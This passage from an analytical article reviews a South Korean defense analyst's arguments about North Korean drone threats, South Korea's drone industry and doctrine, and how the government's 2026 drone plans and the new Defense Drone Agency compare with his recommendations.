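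Yang is closer to the second group on North Korea's intentions, but he is unsure of its abilities. The Korean paper says it is unclear whether the North has actually built advanced autonomous weapons, though it is clearly moving in that direction. The English summary says it is uncertain whether the North can field such weapons "in the near term". His forecast of exhausted air defenses does not depend on autonomy, because even a drone without AI can force a defender to fire. Autonomy matters more for his claim that North Korea will combine detection, decision and attack in a single fast cycle.

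### South Korea's weaknesses and his recommendations

South Korea has about 1,200 military drones, which Yang ranks second in Asia after China. In the Chosun Ilbo in March, he compared that number with about 5,000 in China and 12,000 in the United States, and said many of South Korea's drones were for reconnaissance and very few were suicide drones. In the May paper, he is less concerned with the number of drones than with how the equipment works together. Frontline units have some detectors, jammers and short-range weapons but lack the doctrine and network to use them as one system. The main air defenses also remain weak against large numbers of small, low-flying targets.

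He also blames politics. He writes that after the "Pyongyang drone incident", talk of abolishing the Drone Operations Command made the military reluctant to use drones. Yang does not explain in either version of the paper why the incident was so serious. Prosecutors said that Yoon Suk-yeol's government had sent military drones into North Korea to help justify his 2024 attempt to impose martial law, and in June 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison over the incident. Yang's concern that officers will become afraid to experiment is reasonable, but the case also gave the new government a reason to want tighter control.

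Only the Korean text contains his full recommendations. He wants the armed forces to have drones that commanders are willing to use up like shells, and a layered defense of AI-based detection, electronic warfare, interceptor drones and lasers. He would also involve the intelligence agencies, which he considers more flexible than the military in planning and funding new technology.

Yang wants a government-wide national strategy that covers both drones and counter-drone defenses. Under it, the government would check how much the country depends on foreign parts, look for security risks in foreign drones, and connect the separate defenses of the military, police and local authorities. He says the hardest task is finding radio frequencies to reserve for drones.

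Yang argues that a rule reserving military drones for small and medium-sized companies kept large manufacturers out from the mid-2000s until 2020. He wants both large firms and startups to take part, and motors, batteries, sensors and communications equipment to be made in South Korea. His view of the industry is not consistent. In the Iran article he called the country's capacity to produce drones world-class, but nine days later he described an industry that had failed to expand and relied on potential enemies for essential parts.

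He also says that South Korea cannot complete a drone supply chain alone, and proposes discussing cooperation at the annual meeting of the South Korean and American defense ministers before extending it to Japan. In his June 19 article for Segye Ilbo, he suggests that South Korea make tactical suicide drones, Japan make naval drones and key components, and the United States supply AI for autonomous operation. The three would share standards and guarantee one another's production in a crisis. He does not discuss whether Japan would accept that commitment, or how Koreans would react to depending on Japan for military parts in wartime.

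### The 2026 drone plan and the new agency

By June the government was doing some of what Yang had asked for. On June 4 it announced a strategy to create about 2 trillion won of public demand for drones over five years, with a coordinating body in the prime minister's office (Jeong, 2026, *앞으로 5년 동안 2조원 규모 공공수요 드론 시장 만든다*). Yang responded on June 19 that where and how South Korea would use the drones mattered more than the amount.

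On June 26, the defense ministry published its own plan to produce 110,000 drones by 2029 and quickly buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea planning to expand its drone capabilities against North Korea*. Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back promised to use only South Korean components. His promise goes further than Yang's proposal, which called for more domestic parts but also a shared supply chain with Japan and the United States.

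The ministry's plan made large numbers of cheap drones official policy, which weakens Yang's charge that Seoul buys advanced platforms and neglects mass production. He made the charge in May, before the ministry published the plan, but the English summary of July 3 came out afterward and repeats the charge without mentioning the plan.

Yang still has a case, because his argument is about how many drones a country can make after a war begins, while the announced targets are for purchases and stocks. *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) reports that about 60,000 of the drones would be for training, so they would not add directly to combat strength. Yang notes that Russia recently launched 600 suicide drones at Ukrainian cities in one day. At that rate, 20,000 drones would last about 33 days.

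The training drones are part of a policy Yang had already criticized. The ministry wants all 500,000 service members to be able to fly a drone as they would use a personal firearm. In May he argued that teaching soldiers to fly drones without deciding how units would fight with them would produce little combat power. He also doubted that South Korean companies could supply even the training drones, about 11,000 of which the ministry planned to introduce in 2026.

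On November 2 the ministry held a launch ceremony for the Defense Drone Agency, which replaced the Drone Operations Command. The agency has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the old headquarters, and commands no combat units. It will coordinate requirements, test equipment and help the military buy drones faster, while the services carry out reconnaissance and strikes, according to *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (Bahk, 2026).

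In March Yang had opposed abolishing the command, arguing that South Korea should not weaken its central drone organization as drones became more important. The reform keeps a central body for development but gives up central command of operations. Officials defended that choice by pointing to Ukraine, where drones had spread from special units to ordinary divisions, brigades and battalions. Yang himself had described Ukraine giving drones to platoons and squads in 2024, so his preferred example partly supports the ministry.

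His criticism of procurement holds up best. In May he complained that years-long testing and production procedures could not keep up with software that changes in weeks or months. Ministry officials now say much the same. They want a system that certifies commercial drones in advance, but in November they were still seeking a separate law for faster purchases. Bahk also quoted Shin Jong-woo, secretary-general of KODEF, the forum where Yang used to work, who said that buying takes "far too long" and that the military keeps fitting drones with expensive systems. Shin's view supports Yang's, but their shared background makes his support less independent than an outsider's would be.

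South Korea's budget for drones and counter-drone systems would rise from about 670 billion won (Liu Bei, 2026, *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形*) to about 806 billion won under the 2027 proposal (Park Su-chan, 2026, *드론·대드론에 8000억…한국군 중복투자 우려*). Park raised the concern that the military was paying for several systems with similar functions. Liu, writing in a Chinese military newspaper, reported that a South Korean loitering munition had crashed into the sea after takeoff in two consecutive launches from a navy ship in August. More South Korean drones crashed at a demonstration in Pocheon in September, according to Oh (2026), in *北 '드론 30종'의 허와 실… 대기업 족쇄 풀면 南이 앞선다*.

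These failures point to a problem that is easy to miss in Yang's argument about numbers. An army can afford to lose cheap drones to the enemy, but mass-producing an unreliable design only multiplies the failures. North Korea's display of about 30 types of drone in late October doesn't prove that they are reliable or produced on a large scale either. On November 11, Ahn's successor as defense minister, Kang Shin-chul, told lawmakers that the South still had the stronger conventional forces but that the North was closing the gap in science and technology (Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*).
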